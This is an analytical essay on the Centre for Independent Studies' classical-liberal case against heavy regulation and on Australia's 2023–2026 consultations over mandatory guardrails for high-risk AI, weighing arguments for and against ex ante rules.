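# The Centre for Independent Studies and the case against heavy AI regulation

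## The Centre for Independent Studies and its approach to regulation, 1976 to 2022

The Centre for Independent Studies (CIS) is a think tank in Sydney that campaigns for free markets and limited government. Greg Lindsay, then a high school mathematics teacher in the city's west, founded it in 1976. Its philosophy is classical liberalism, the view that individual liberty, private property and open markets should be the rule, and that government must justify each restriction on them.

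Lindsay began with a post office box and a backyard shed. *From humble beginnings…*, the Centre for Independent Studies' own history, traces Lindsay's strategy to the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek had argued in a 1949 essay that intellectuals pass political ideas on to everyone else, and Lindsay decided he faced "an intellectual problem, not a political problem". He held a first seminar in October 1976 and a conference on government intervention in 1978. By 1980 he had enough money from business supporters to rent an office. One supporter was Hugh Morgan, then an executive director of the Western Mining Corporation, according to SourceWatch's *Centre for Independent Studies*.

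CIS worked mainly on economics until the mid-1980s, when it added family policy and welfare, and later education, health, Indigenous affairs and foreign policy. Its *CIS Impact Report* (2025) lists education, housing, energy, fiscal policy and civic culture as the year's main fields. Technology is on neither list, and CIS's work on it is scattered across papers and columns. CIS is also small. When Paul Kelly (2016), a journalist at *The Australian*, interviewed Lindsay for CIS's magazine *Policy*, CIS had 27 permanent staff and a budget of a little over A$3 million a year.

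Michael Stutchbury, a former editor-in-chief of *The Australian Financial Review*, became the Centre's executive director in 2025. He replaced Tom Switzer, who had succeeded Lindsay. In the Centre's announcement, *The Incoming Executive Director of CIS*, Stutchbury cited Australia's weak productivity as a reason for taking the job. Nicholas Moore chairs the board.

### Money and political position

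CIS accepts no government funding or commissioned research, according to its annual review, *PRECIS 2023* (2023). Its income comes from members, donors, businesses and foundations. However, *The Sydney Morning Herald* reported in December 2020 that the Reserve Bank of Australia, the central bank, had been paying $20,000 a year to CIS and another think tank, the Sydney Institute, since the early 2000s. The bank's governor defended the payments as support for independent bodies that contribute to debates within the bank's remit.

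CIS discloses much less about its private funding. On its website, it promises to hold donors' names "in strict confidence" and allows them to earmark gifts for a policy area or research project. It also says that supporters do not direct its research. A donor can fund work on a subject without choosing its conclusions, but outsiders cannot check whether this is so, or find out whether any technology company donates.

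CIS has no formal link to a political party, but it is more sympathetic to the Liberal Party, the main centre-right party, than to centre-left Labor. In April 2023, for example, Switzer, then executive director, wrote a column for *The Spectator Australia* headlined "Australia's Labor Dark Ages will end in a Liberal victory". The education scholar Bob Lingard called CIS a "conservative right wing advocacy think tank" in *Think tanks, 'policy experts' and 'ideas for' education policy making in Australia* (2016). Lindsay preferred to call it economically conservative and socially liberal.

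CIS's views on past governments do not fit neatly under a party label. It gives much of the credit for Australia's modern prosperity to the Labor governments of Bob Hawke and Paul Keating, which floated the currency, cut tariffs and deregulated finance in the 1980s and 1990s. *Policy is what counts, not post-modernism*, a CIS column from early 2026, repeats that praise and rejects academics' claims that the Atlas Network, an international association of pro-market think tanks, directs or funds CIS's work. Lindsay told Kelly that the Liberal government of Malcolm Fraser had been a disappointment and that social spending under a later Liberal prime minister, John Howard, had added to the country's problems.

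CIS's publications carry a notice that their views belong to the authors and do not necessarily reflect those of its staff or directors. The phrase "CIS's position" is therefore slightly imprecise, but it is still meaningful because Lindsay told Kelly that he was the organisation's "intellectual gatekeeper" and still checked everything it published.

### Ways of regulating

The Australian Capital Territory (ACT), which contains Canberra, legalised ride-booking services such as Uber from 30 October 2015. Drivers had to pay $150 a year for a licence and accreditation, and to obtain a vehicle inspection, a police check and a driving-history check. These requirements are an example of ex ante regulation, meaning rules that a business must meet before it sells or uses a product. The alternative is liability after harm has occurred. For example, a driver whose bad brakes injure a passenger would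 have to pay compensation.

Technology-neutral law governs conduct or harm, such as discrimination or deception, whatever technology people use. A ban on dangerous driving is technology-neutral because it applies to both taxi and Uber drivers. The ACT's licensing scheme was less neutral, since only taxis could pick up passengers at ranks or on the street. An article in The Canberra Times, *digital economy offers wealth of opportunity*, objected that special rules for a new industry can become red tape as industries change and merge.

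An economy-wide AI law is a single statute covering AI in all sectors. It would put the software that sets a passenger's fare under the same act as a hospital's diagnostic program and a bank's credit model. A government could instead amend its transport, health and banking laws separately. The mandatory guardrails that Australia proposed for high-risk AI in September 2024 were ex ante duties that it could have enacted either way.

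The Centre for Independent Studies' *Uber gets green light in ACT* says that there were good arguments against regulating ride-sharing at all, but that the ACT's rules imposed no disproportionate costs and gave drivers legal certainty. It instead criticises the taxi industry, which had won a cut in its own licence fee from $20,000 to $5,000 and was still fighting ride-sharing.

### The argument against regulation and the replies to it

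*Addressing Australia's Productivity Problem*, an August 2025 paper from the Centre for Independent Studies, proposed a Charter of Regulatory Effectiveness to make regulators review and justify their rules. The reasoning behind such proposals is much older. Economists usually defend regulation by arguing that government should correct market failures, in which a real market falls short of perfect competition. Lindsay attacked this argument in his foreword to *How Markets Work* (1998) by Israel Kirzner, an economist at New York University. Every real market falls short of the ideal, he wrote, so the test leaves the scope for intervention "virtually unlimited". He also argued that officials are neither all-knowing nor selfless, and that government may create a new failure when it tries to correct an existing one.

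Hayek argued in a 1945 essay that nobody, including officials, ever holds all the facts on which an economy runs, because they are scattered among millions of people. In *The Role of the Entrepreneur in the Economic System*, a lecture he gave for CIS in 1984, Kirzner described how a market uses those facts anyway. Someone notices that a good is cheap in one place and expensive in another, buys it in the first and sells it in the second, and so narrows the price gap. The profit is a reward for spotting an error that others had overlooked. The same holds for an entrepreneur who turns ordinary materials into a product that nobody had thought of. On Kirzner's account, the process requires only that the law leave people free to enter the market.

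Hayek was writing about central planners. The American foundation FEE extends the point to regulators and calls them "nearly as knowledge-deprived". For many rules, that is overstated. A planner has to know how much steel a country needs, but an official can require working brakes knowing only that failed brakes kill people. The argument is stronger when the product is new and the official must guess which of its uses will be dangerous.

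In the Centre for Independent Studies' *Much to learn from Hayek on efficiency*, which draws on a 2008 CIS seminar, the economist Nicholas Gruen agreed with Hayek about planned economies but pointed out that large companies plan centrally too. Toyota collected local knowledge by paying assembly-line workers to meet regularly and suggest improvements, and Gruen thought governments could learn to do something similar. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom the blog Knowledge Problem quotes, also accepts that knowledge is dispersed, but he concludes that regulators should count costs and benefits as well as they can, since no better method is available.

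Another reply is that even if knowledge is scattered, the seller often knows what matters and the buyer does not. A passenger cannot inspect a stranger's brakes at the kerb, and if passengers cannot tell safe cars from unsafe ones, careful drivers cannot charge more for a ride. Classical liberals can answer that customer ratings provide this information without any law, but ratings probably reflect a driver's manners more than the condition of the brakes.

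Another argument against heavy regulation is that it has costs nobody sees. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, in *What we're not seeing here*, traces the idea to the nineteenth-century French writer Frédéric Bastiat. In his parable of the broken window, everyone sees the work that the repair gives the glazier, but nobody sees what the owner would otherwise have bought. With regulation, the unseen cost is a product that arrives late or never. Econlib, in *hearing aids in airpods*, asks how many months earlier people with poor hearing could have used Apple's earphones as hearing aids if regulation had not prevented it. CIS applied the argument to taxis in *Taxi! Reinvigorating Competition in the Taxi Market*, which reported that a New South Wales licence was worth $260,000 in 1998, while peak-hour customers commonly waited an hour or more. Licence owners knew exactly what the restrictions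 were worth to them, but passengers had no comparable figure for what they lost by having fewer taxis.

But a rule's benefits can be just as invisible. Nobody can name the passenger whom a brake inspection saved. In a paper on the economic effects of regulation, Statistics Canada researchers note that measures of economic performance miss its social, health and environmental effects, which a full account has to include. Kirzner's market improves because people make mistakes and others profit by correcting them. This works well for a badly priced good but poorly for a death or a poisoned river, which later compensation cannot undo. The strength of the case for acting in advance therefore depends on how likely irreversible damage is and how much harm a delay would do. Neither Bastiat nor Kirzner gives a general answer to those questions.

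The last part of the argument is that uniform requirements weigh more heavily on smaller firms relative to their size, and the Australian Treasury's *Regulation and small business* reports survey evidence that they do. A form that takes a week to complete, for example, uses a far larger share of staff time at a company of five people than at a bank. Kirzner added that those who stand to lose from a new competitor tend to press for obstacles to its entry. An established firm may therefore welcome a costly rule if the rule costs its rivals more.

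The evidence here is less clear than the reasoning. John Kitching, in *A Burden on Business?*, reviewed research on regulation and small firms and found that many studies had "inadequate conceptualisation". Governments can also set lighter duties for small firms, although the Treasury article warns that some will then avoid growing past the threshold. Harm to third parties does not shrink with the size of the company. A pedestrian hit by a car did not agree to the risk, and the injury is the same whether the operator has one car or a thousand.

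Classical liberals still accept some rules. They believe that markets need courts, property rights and enforceable contracts, and they accept laws against violence, fraud and harm to others. Lindsay named the rule of law among CIS's founding principles. On child protection, where CIS pressed the state to act sooner against failing families, he told Kelly that "sometimes the damage is too great and you've got to do something". The dispute is over the burden of proof. Classical liberals want the government to show that a harm is real, that existing law does not already cover it, and that the remedy will do less damage than the harm.

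### Online content and social media

CIS writers applied those demands to three attempts to regulate the internet, two by Liberal-led governments and one by Labor. *Shooting the Messenger* (Gibson 2000) criticised a 1999 law under which the broadcasting regulator could order Australian hosts to take down prohibited material. Heath Gibson argued that police were already using the Crimes Act against people who distributed child pornography online, and that better funding for those investigations might achieve more than a new censorship scheme. He cited a consultant's estimate that compliance could cost the industry about $150 million, and he doubted that amateur publishers could afford expert advice on how censors would classify their pages. He also objected that the law was likely to control online material more tightly than books or films. That is a fairly modest argument for technology-neutral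 law, since he accepted the aim of stopping child abuse and disputed the means.

Labor's plan for a compulsory internet filter drew a similar response. *Why Kevin Rudd's internet censorship plan will not work*, by the network engineer Mark Newton, appeared in the summer 2008–09 issue of the Centre for Independent Studies' journal *Policy*. Newton predicted that users would get around the filter with encrypted connections, so police with interception warrants would be unable to read what they intercepted. He also expected the secret blacklist to leak and criminals to use it as a directory of illegal sites.

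The fullest statement of this approach is Monica Wilkie's *Australians' Attitudes to Social Media* (2021), which CIS published a month after Parliament made large platforms bargain with news publishers over payment. Wilkie urged governments to stop adding laws on social media and to consider repealing some. She noted that defamation and racial vilification law already applied online. She judged further intervention "premature" because the companies were new, knew about their problems and were working on them. She thought Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove posts, would be more effective than a regulator far from the business.

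Wilkie's evidence was a YouGov poll of 1,024 adults that CIS commissioned in February 2021. Asked whether they would support more regulation if they lost some content they could currently see or share, 41.8% said yes. In a 2019 Essential poll that mentioned no such loss, 80% had favoured tighter regulation. The large gap illustrates Bastiat's point, though the two polls also differed in date and wording. Even when told of the loss, more YouGov respondents supported further regulation than opposed it (36.6%). Most thought that social media connected people, but more judged its effect on society negative (45%) than positive (37.5%), which is hard to reconcile with Wilkie's conclusion that Australians take an optimistic view.

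Her case for waiting also has weak spots. The Oversight Board was not yet fully in operation when she predicted that it would outperform a regulator. She also argued that by the time society agrees on how to use social media, a newer technology will have displaced it. By that reasoning, it would never be the right time to regulate any fast-moving technology.

CIS differed from the Liberal Party on this subject. Wilkie rejected Liberal senator Andrew Bragg's description of the big technology companies as a new kind of utility, arguing that competitors could easily enter the market. In her poll, half of those who voted for the Coalition, the Liberals' alliance with the rural National Party, supported regulation even if it meant losing content, a higher share than among any other party's voters. The Liberal MP Paul Fletcher (2024) later defended the regulation of online content and recalled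 the Christchurch mosque attack of March 2019, which the gunman livestreamed on Facebook. Tanvi Nair (2023), in *Promoting safety, protecting freedom*, likewise argued that violent and extremist material had ended the era of self-regulation. Fletcher and Nair base their argument on harm to third parties, which a poll about what users would miss does not measure.

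## The consultations on safe AI and mandatory guardrails, 2023 to 2024

On 1 June 2023 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, and invited comments until 4 August. It asked whether the country had the right arrangements for governing AI. The department wanted views on regulations, technical standards, voluntary principles and business practices, according to *Submission: Safe and Responsible AI* (Floreani, 2023), a response for the campaign group Digital Rights Watch.

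Some early critics said the government planned to do too little. In its *Submission response to AI regulation discussion paper* (2023), Gradient Institute argued that the department had failed to fit its controls to the risks of each application and had overlooked the dangers to public safety from "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

In January 2024 the Australian Government published *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*. It promised to work with industry on a voluntary safety standard and on labels or watermarks for AI-generated material, and to set up an expert advisory body, while it considered compulsory duties. It had found broad agreement among respondents, who were not a random sample of the public, that voluntary commitments would not prevent harm. It also wanted low-risk uses, such as planning parcel deliveries or monitoring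 the weather, to go ahead almost unimpeded. The effect of any compulsory duties would therefore depend heavily on where it drew the line between low and high risk.

### The September 2024 proposals

The government proposed ten mandatory guardrails in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), a second paper with the same title as the first. The guardrails would have been legal duties for the developers and deployers of high-risk AI. A developer builds, trains or adapts an AI system. A deployer uses one to provide a product or service, as a bank does when it assesses loans with a credit model it has bought. The bank's customers would have had no duties. The government later abandoned the guardrails, and in *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point*, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) criticised what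 it offered instead.

The department wanted developers and deployers to:

1. publish an accountability process that sets out who is responsible for what, how staff are trained and how the organisation will comply;
2. look for risks before and during use, and reduce them in proportion to their severity and likelihood;
3. obtain training data legally, disclose its sources, check it for bias and keep it secure;
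4. test a system before release and monitor it afterwards;
5. make sure that a qualified person can understand the system and intervene or reverse its decisions;
6. tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them and when they are dealing with an AI system, and do their best to make AI-generated content detectable;
7. give people a way to complain about a system or contest its decisions;
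8. share information along the supply chain, so that deployers learn a system's limits and developers hear about its failures;
9. keep technical records and hand them to the authorities on request;
10. carry out a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the system meets the other guardrails, before it goes on the market, and repeat it periodically and after any significant change.

The last duty shows most clearly that this was ex ante regulation. The department left open whether a regulator, an outside firm or the developer itself would do the assessment. Letting developers assess themselves would make the duty much cheaper to meet and probably much weaker.

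The department gave several reasons for acting before harm occurs. AI can spread a mistake across the economy quickly, and its decisions are often hard to trace. Many existing laws also place duties on the business that uses a model rather than the company that developed it. The department compared AI with medicines, food and chemicals, which governments already regulate under uncertainty. It drew some of its evidence from the Senate's 2024 inquiry on adopting AI, where the Australian Electoral Commission had reported cases of AI-generated material in election campaigns. In one, a robocall imitating President Joe Biden's voice urged Americans not to vote in a primary. The department was more cautious about the possibility that people might lose control of autonomous systems, saying that the likelihood and severity were unclear.

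#### What counted as high-risk

The department proposed principles for deciding whether a use was high-risk and asked whether a list of uses, as in the European Union (EU), would be better. Under the principles, an organisation would consider the possible harm to:

- a person's human rights;
- a person's physical or mental health or safety;
- a person's legal position, including their access to essential services;
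- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups;
- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law.

It would then weigh how severe and widespread the harm might be, taking into account its likelihood and any safeguards.

Under this test, software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would be high-risk, because it can shut people out of work and discriminate. A program that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be. The department was less sure about automated rostering, which could be high-risk if it ignored an employee's caring duties. Facial recognition could be high-risk or not, depending on its use, since unlocking a phone is very different from deciding who can receive a government service.

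Principles are attractive because they can cover uses nobody has thought of yet. But a small company could not look up its product on a list, and almost any system could have some adverse effect on someone. Classification would have depended mostly on how severe those effects were, and the department gave no threshold for severity.

#### General-purpose models

People can use or adapt a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, for many purposes. The department put these models in a separate category because nobody can foresee all their uses. In one place it described the category as covering only advanced, highly capable models. Later it proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models, and its definition didn't mention size or ability. A small model that a university had released for free would have fallen under the second version but not the first.

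The department asked whether it should narrow the category, for instance by setting a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 computing operations used in training. It also proposed requiring all developers of general-purpose models to test for dangerous abilities by trying to provoke them, and requiring any organisation training a large state-of-the-art model that might have such abilities to tell the government. This partly addressed Gradient Institute's complaint about frontier models.

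#### Three ways to make the guardrails law

Under the first option, the government would add the guardrails to existing laws one by one. Businesses already know these laws, and the government could learn as it went. The department's main worry was that regulators would move at different speeds and define the same terms differently. It also said that this option could impose duties before sale only where a regulator already had the power to do so. Parliament could meet that objection by giving regulators new powers when it amends the laws, though it would have to do so many times.

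The second option was framework legislation, a single statute that would set out the definitions and the guardrails. Neither would have force until Parliament amended other laws to refer to them, and existing regulators would then enforce the guardrails with their current penalties. Definitions would be consistent, but any gap between the existing laws would remain, and those laws might still not cover developers.

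The third option was an economy-wide AI law with its own enforcement powers and an independent regulator, which could be a new body or an existing one. It was the only option that would apply directly to developers in every sector. To avoid duplication, the department suggested that a sector's own law should prevail where it was at least as strict. Canada's AI bill, for example, left out medical devices because another law already covered them. The Australian Academy of Science supported this option for consistency across the economy.

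### The Centre for Independent Studies during the consultations

Web searches found no CIS submission to either consultation or to the Senate inquiry, but only the department's and the Senate's full lists of submissions could confirm whether CIS made one.

The only known CIS item on AI from these two years is *Will AI Destroy us all?*, an interview with Larry Marshall, a scientist and technology executive. The CIS released it on 7 March 2024 on *Liberalism in Question*, its podcast hosted by Rob Forsyth, which discusses current affairs from a classical-liberal perspective.

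According to CIS's summary, Marshall argued that AI would bring prosperity and that fear of its destructive potential was a myth. He said AI was built on algorithms and had no consciousness. But he advocated "essential regulation" and education to deal with AI-driven cybercrime and ensure responsible use. He also wanted government and industry to invest more in AI expertise.

This is weak evidence of what CIS thought. Marshall was a guest, and the interview came out six months before the guardrails did, so it cannot be a response to them. The summary does not specify which regulation he considered essential. A law against AI-assisted fraud would fit the description, and so would much of what the department later proposed. However, CIS wrote that Marshall "dismantles the myth" of destructive AI, which suggests that it liked his optimism. It also reported his support for regulation without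 objecting.

### Existing law first

Other bodies did specifically oppose new AI rules. Stephen King, a commissioner at the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic advisory body, argued against them several times. *Don't overregulate AI, warns productivity chief* (Gearin, 2023) reports that King told a conference in December 2023 that regulators should focus on how people use AI rather than on the technology. He said they should first ask whether consumer, copyright, privacy or discrimination law already covers a use. If the answer is unclear, they should see whether they can clarify the law, and make new rules only for the gaps that remain.

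King's motive was economic. In *The right approach to AI regulation* (King, 2024), he pointed to twenty years of poor productivity growth, which AI could help to reverse. In *The best way to regulate AI might be not to specifically regulate AI* (King, 2024), published in the month of the proposals, he acknowledged risks including deepfakes, abuses of privacy, algorithmic decisions that nobody can appeal against and large job losses.

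His approach had some success, as two regulators had addressed AI without needing an AI Act. The online safety regulator had used a 2021 law to register a binding code that requires search engines to keep child sexual abuse material out of AI-generated results. The code came into force in March 2024. The medicines regulator had issued guidance on medical software that may include large language models.

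Cases are harder when the law already forbids the harm but the victim cannot prove it. In its July 2023 submission, the Australian Human Rights Commission cited résumé-reviewing software that discriminated against women applying for engineering jobs. Technology-neutral discrimination law prohibits this, but it is less effective when the technology hides the evidence. A woman who is rejected may not know that software made the decision, let alone how it treated the men. The duties to disclose AI decisions, hear complaints and keep records would help her use the right she already has.

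King could accept all of this and still prefer to put those duties into discrimination law, which is roughly the department's first option. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the form of the law. The proposals did have a real weakness by King's test, though. The department described types of gap, such as unclear responsibility and a lack of rules for training models, and had set aside $4.2 million to clarify and strengthen existing laws. But it was still asking the public where the greatest gaps were, and it would map existing regulators' powers in detail only if it decided to write an AI Act, whereas King would have wanted that work done before the decision.

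### Fast cars and foreseeable uses

The Menzies Research Centre (MRC), a think tank affiliated with the Liberal Party, accused the government of trying to prevent "[imagined] harms before they arise" and predicted that its approach would crush innovation (MRC 2024). It compared the proposals to banning the development of fast cars because drivers might speed, instead of making speeding illegal.

The MRC itself supplied the word in square brackets. The department had described harms that had already happened, including the arrest of an innocent man after facial recognition software misidentified him. It also cited a count of almost 150,000 new deepfake pornographic videos on the 40 most-used sites in the first nine months of 2023, more than in all previous years combined. These harms were real, though the guardrails might not have stopped them.

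The comparison with cars does not fit the text well either. The department asked whether the government should ban any uses of AI, but the guardrails themselves banned none. They would have required tests and safeguards before sale. Australia similarly requires car manufacturers to meet design standards, and it also makes speeding illegal. If anything, the analogy probably supports combining rules for the maker with penalties for the driver.

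The MRC also objected to the department's wording that developers would have to address risks in "all foreseeable use cases by their clients". The department wrote that only about developers of general-purpose models. It also said that clients should assess the risks of their own use, and it required safeguards only in proportion to the risk. Even so, it is hard to say where such a duty would end. People use the same chatbot to draft contracts, ask about chest pains and write phishing emails, and its developer can foresee all three. A company advised by cautious lawyers might keep a model out of Australia rather than guess how much it had to do to comply.

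The proposal had a further problem that the MRC did not raise in that passage. The department wanted to cover general-purpose models because some of their risks are unforeseeable, yet its risk-management guardrail aimed to reduce known or foreseeable risks. The duties to test for dangerous abilities and to monitor a model after release are better suited to unforeseeable risks. A narrower proposal might have kept those two duties for the most capable models and left most of the rest to deployers, who know what they are using the model for.

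### Sector objectives and public trust

In *Comments to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (Omaar, 2024), the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank that studies data and technology policy, urged policymakers to define objectives for each sector before imposing guardrails.

This point does apply to the guardrails as written, which mostly prescribe procedures. Guardrail 4, for example, calls for measurable standards of performance, but the choice of measure depends on the system and its use. A recruitment company could test its software, keep its records and pass its assessment without anyone deciding how large a gap between men's and women's success rates is too large. The department itself accepted that a system may be harmless in one sector and dangerous in another. Omaar's remedy would take time, and it works less well for general-purpose models, which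 do not belong to any one sector.

The center also questioned the department's claim that guardrails would build trust and so encourage people to adopt AI. It argued that once a basic level of regulation exists, more rules do not necessarily increase trust, which tends to grow as people gain experience of a technology (Center for Data Innovation, 2024). Its evidence was a 2018 study of privacy rules and internet use by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, with which it is affiliated. That study is only indirect evidence about AI. But the department asserted that low trust was slowing adoption and that guardrails would be critical to raising trust, and it is fair to ask for evidence of the second claim.

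However, people whose employers impose an AI system on them will gain experience of it but may not come to trust it. Citing a study of Australian workers by the Human Technology Institute (HTI) at the University of Technology Sydney, the department had noted that workers may feel excluded from discussions about AI in their workplaces. In its own later submission, HTI (2024) described its aim as developing tools and policy that keep new technologies safe and fair and stop them entrenching inequality. In any case, the argument about trust does not address the department's other ground. A rule that prevents wrongful arrests would be worth having even if it did not increase anyone's trust in AI.

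### Would the guardrails have worked?

The Actuaries Institute took the department's aims seriously but doubted its method would achieve them. In an article for *PROGRESS 2050*, published by the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA), it argued that the guardrails would probably not control several of the harms the department had used to justify them. It also warned that applying them bluntly could hurt people, for instance in safety systems and notices to consumers, and objected to a single regime for such different uses.

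Deepfake pornography illustrates the first point. Guardrail 6 would require developers to use their best efforts to ensure people can detect AI-generated images. But a label does not undo the humiliation of the woman in the picture, and a man who runs a free model on his own computer can try to remove the label. A criminal law against making or sharing such images would address the conduct directly.

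The department had partly anticipated the second point. It acknowledged that real-time human control can make some systems less reliable, and it would have allowed a person to review the system and reverse its decision later. That is reasonable for a refused loan but makes little sense for a car that brakes automatically to avoid a child, because nobody can usefully reverse the braking afterwards. The department said it would tailor the guardrails to each system's risks but had not yet explained how.

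The department largely agreed with its critics that cost was a further difficulty. It accepted that record keeping can be a major burden, especially for small and medium-sized businesses, and suggested that they might submit less detailed documents, as in the EU. It also hoped that rules close to those of the EU and Canada would spare exporters from complying with several different systems, but companies that sell only in Australia would gain little from that.

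## Productivity, the proposed charter and the government's changes of course, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025 Australia's Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, held a roundtable on economic reform and productivity. CIS published three papers on productivity that month. The papers contain the think tank's fullest recent argument about regulation, but none discusses AI policy.

The economist Jim Cox wrote two of the three, including the Centre for Independent Studies paper that proposed the Charter of Regulatory Effectiveness. He had run the New South Wales pricing tribunal for nine years and was deputy chair of the Australian Energy Regulator until June 2024.

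### Why regulation slows innovation

Officials need simple categories to administer a rule, and Cox argues that innovative products tend not to fit the existing ones. An app that connects passengers with private drivers, for example, is not quite a taxi company. Regulation can therefore delay a new product even if nobody intended it to.

In *The Productivity Problem*, Cox (2025) adds that regulators work through successive rounds of consultation and submissions. An established firm can point to what its product already does, but an innovator often cannot show that a new product's benefits to society will exceed its costs, because nobody has used it yet.

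The evidence that this has damaged the economy is weaker than the reasoning. Labour productivity growth in the market sector fell from 2.4% a year in the first half of the period from 1995–96 to 2023–24 to 1.2% a year in the second. The Institute of Public Affairs, another free-market think tank, used machine learning to count the restrictions in federal Acts and found 23,558 in 1977 and 122,798 in 2019. Cox puts the increase at 10% a year, but that is a simple average, and the compound rate is about 4%. The count also gives a minor paperwork requirement the same weight as a ban.

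Cox points out that productivity growth also slowed in other rich countries, so Australian regulation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. He also suggests that values have changed. The share of Australians who call work very important in life fell from 51% in the mid-1990s to 33% in the most recent survey.

### The charter

Cox wants the federal, state and territory parliaments to enact a charter with four elements:

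1. Heads of regulators and government departments would become stewards of their rules. They would have to keep them up to date and remove those that no longer serve a purpose, or advise ministers to do so.
2. The law would set out principles of effective regulation, including the importance of innovation and productivity growth.
3. A central minister, such as the finance minister, would give parliament a public assessment of how well the whole regulatory system meets the principles.
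4. Officials or bodies such as the Productivity Commission would review how whole systems of regulation had worked in practice.

Cox suggests an assessment about every four years, or more often if the responsible official thinks it necessary. Assessments go out of date if they are too rare and become a box-ticking exercise if they are too frequent.

Under the principles, a rule should have a clear purpose, rest on evidence, be as simple as possible and not duplicate another rule. Regulators should consult the people they affect without letting interested parties capture them, work together on problems that involve more than one of them, and decide on time. They should respond in proportion to risk, avoid "excessive risk aversion" and support new businesses where practical. Some of these aims conflict. Cox wants regulation to be both predictable and agile, but a rule that changes often to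 keep up with technology is harder for a business to plan around.

The Centre for Independent Studies paper states that its proposals "do not amount to wholesale deregulation", and the details support this. Cox does not dispute the aims of existing rules, such as consumer safety, and he accepts occupational licensing for health and safety if it is no stricter than necessary. He also welcomes a recent change that requires the competition regulator to examine more mergers, despite some commentators' worries about compliance costs. Checking a merger before it goes ahead is a form of ex ante regulation, so he does not oppose such rules in general.

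*Our Prosperity is Slipping Away* (Stutchbury 2025) put the charter to the government's roundtable in somewhat stronger terms. Cox thought it might be better to put the principles in secondary legislation, which a government can change more easily than an Act, and he wanted regulators to support growth. In Stutchbury's version, parliament would require regulators to "prioritise innovation and economic dynamism". An AI regulator could still put safety first under Cox's wording, but would find that harder under Stutchbury's.

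The charter can fairly be treated as close to CIS's own position, although the paper carries the usual notice that its views are the author's. CIS's executive director presented the proposal to the government, and CIS's *September Appeal Newsletter 2025* (2025) described Cox's companion paper as "our major report".

Whether the paper influenced anyone is unclear. The Productivity Commission had already recommended that regulators act as stewards, and Chalmers had already asked regulators for proposals to improve productivity. Cox mentions both in his paper, so neither can have resulted from it.

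### What CIS published on AI

A few web searches found only one piece on AI by a CIS writer from this period, though CIS staff may have commented in the press. It is an undated essay on universities, probably from late 2025 or 2026, by Steven Schwartz, a CIS senior fellow and former vice-chancellor. Schwartz warns that students will pretend to learn while professors pretend to teach, and writes that AI "can synthesise information, but it can't seek the truth". The essay is much gloomier than the interview CIS released in 2024, but its complaint is about academic standards, and a university could respond by changing its exams without any new law.

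CIS's other work touches on AI only indirectly. Stutchbury complains that governments are re-regulating the labour market in ways that do not suit "accelerating technological change". Cox warns that strict employment protection makes it harder for firms to reorganise when technology changes. Both arguments would apply to an employer that wanted to replace staff with AI, although neither writer mentions that case.

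The Centre for Independent Studies lists among its productivity work a December 2025 paper on how Australia lost its cheap electricity and a submission to the Productivity Commission's energy inquiry. The paper is about smelters, but power costs also matter to data centres. Searches found no submission from the centre to the commission's inquiry on data and digital technology, which covered AI.

AI rules do not seem to have been a priority. Stutchbury named planning and zoning, environmental regulation and inconsistency between rules as the common themes in Australia's regulatory burden.

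### Applying the charter to hiring software

Cox did not apply his principles to AI. The two applications that follow are not his, and CIS has not endorsed them.

AI tools that reject job applicants before anyone reads their applications are already in use. *Our AI bosses must respect human laws and dignity*, by Dyrenfurth, Whitworth and Meagher, reports that workers at one Australian retailer described automated hiring filters and AI-assisted rostering. Staff often learned that a system used AI only by talking to each other on the shop floor. These accounts, from research for the John Curtin Research Centre's *For All of Us* (2026), show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

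Discrimination law already forbids employers to reject applicants because they are women, whether or not they use hiring software. The abandoned guardrails would have added duties to test the software, keep records, tell applicants about it and pass a conformity assessment. Cox's principle against duplication might seem to rule out all of these added duties.

But if a program rejects 500 of 1,000 men and 600 of 1,000 equally qualified women, only someone with the results for all 2,000 people can see the pattern. Duties to keep those results and tell applicants about the software would help enforce the ban on discrimination without duplicating it, and would cost little. Parliament could add these duties to discrimination law, which would also satisfy the principle that regulators' responsibilities should not overlap.

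The conformity assessment is harder to defend. A new company would have to pay for it before making its first sale, and Cox asks for particular care with product standards that might exclude new entrants. Passing would not guarantee fair treatment either, because a program that treats men and women alike at a bank may not do so at a mine, where the applicants are different.

There is still good reason to require some testing before sale, because a flawed program sold to a hundred employers could wrongly reject thousands of people before the first complaint succeeds. Requiring developers to test for bias and give employers the results would catch many such flaws without a formal certificate. The principles probably favour this compromise, but Cox does not rank them, so someone who cared most about new entrants could use them to reject the testing duty as well.

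### Applying it to general-purpose models

The charter is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. The medicines regulator, the privacy regulator and the police might each deal with some uses of the same chatbot, but none of them oversees the model itself. The AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in November 2025, can test models and advise regulators but has no power to regulate the models.

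Under the charter, each steward looks after the rules they are already responsible for, so no steward covers a risk that falls between them. Cox wants regulators to cooperate on shared problems, and a minister could ask for a review, but somebody would first have to notice the gap. The minister's assessment might not reveal it, because it compares existing rules with the principles, which makes a missing rule easy to overlook.

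The principle that decisions should rest on evidence is also hard to apply to harms that have not happened yet. Cox sympathises with innovators who cannot prove a product's benefits in advance, but regulators have the same problem proving its harms. If officials must wait for data on a rare disaster, they cannot act until one has happened.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *From Algorithm to Biology* argues that disclosure after the event is no remedy once biological material designed with the help of AI models has been physically made. It proposes controls at the few places where designs become physical, such as companies that make DNA to order. The United States' framework for screening those orders could serve as a template.

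This would suit Cox's principles better than placing duties on every model's developer, because it has a clear target, affects relatively few firms and works no matter which model produced the design. But it is still ex ante regulation, and it would do nothing about AI-enabled fraud or hacking, because they don't require a laboratory.

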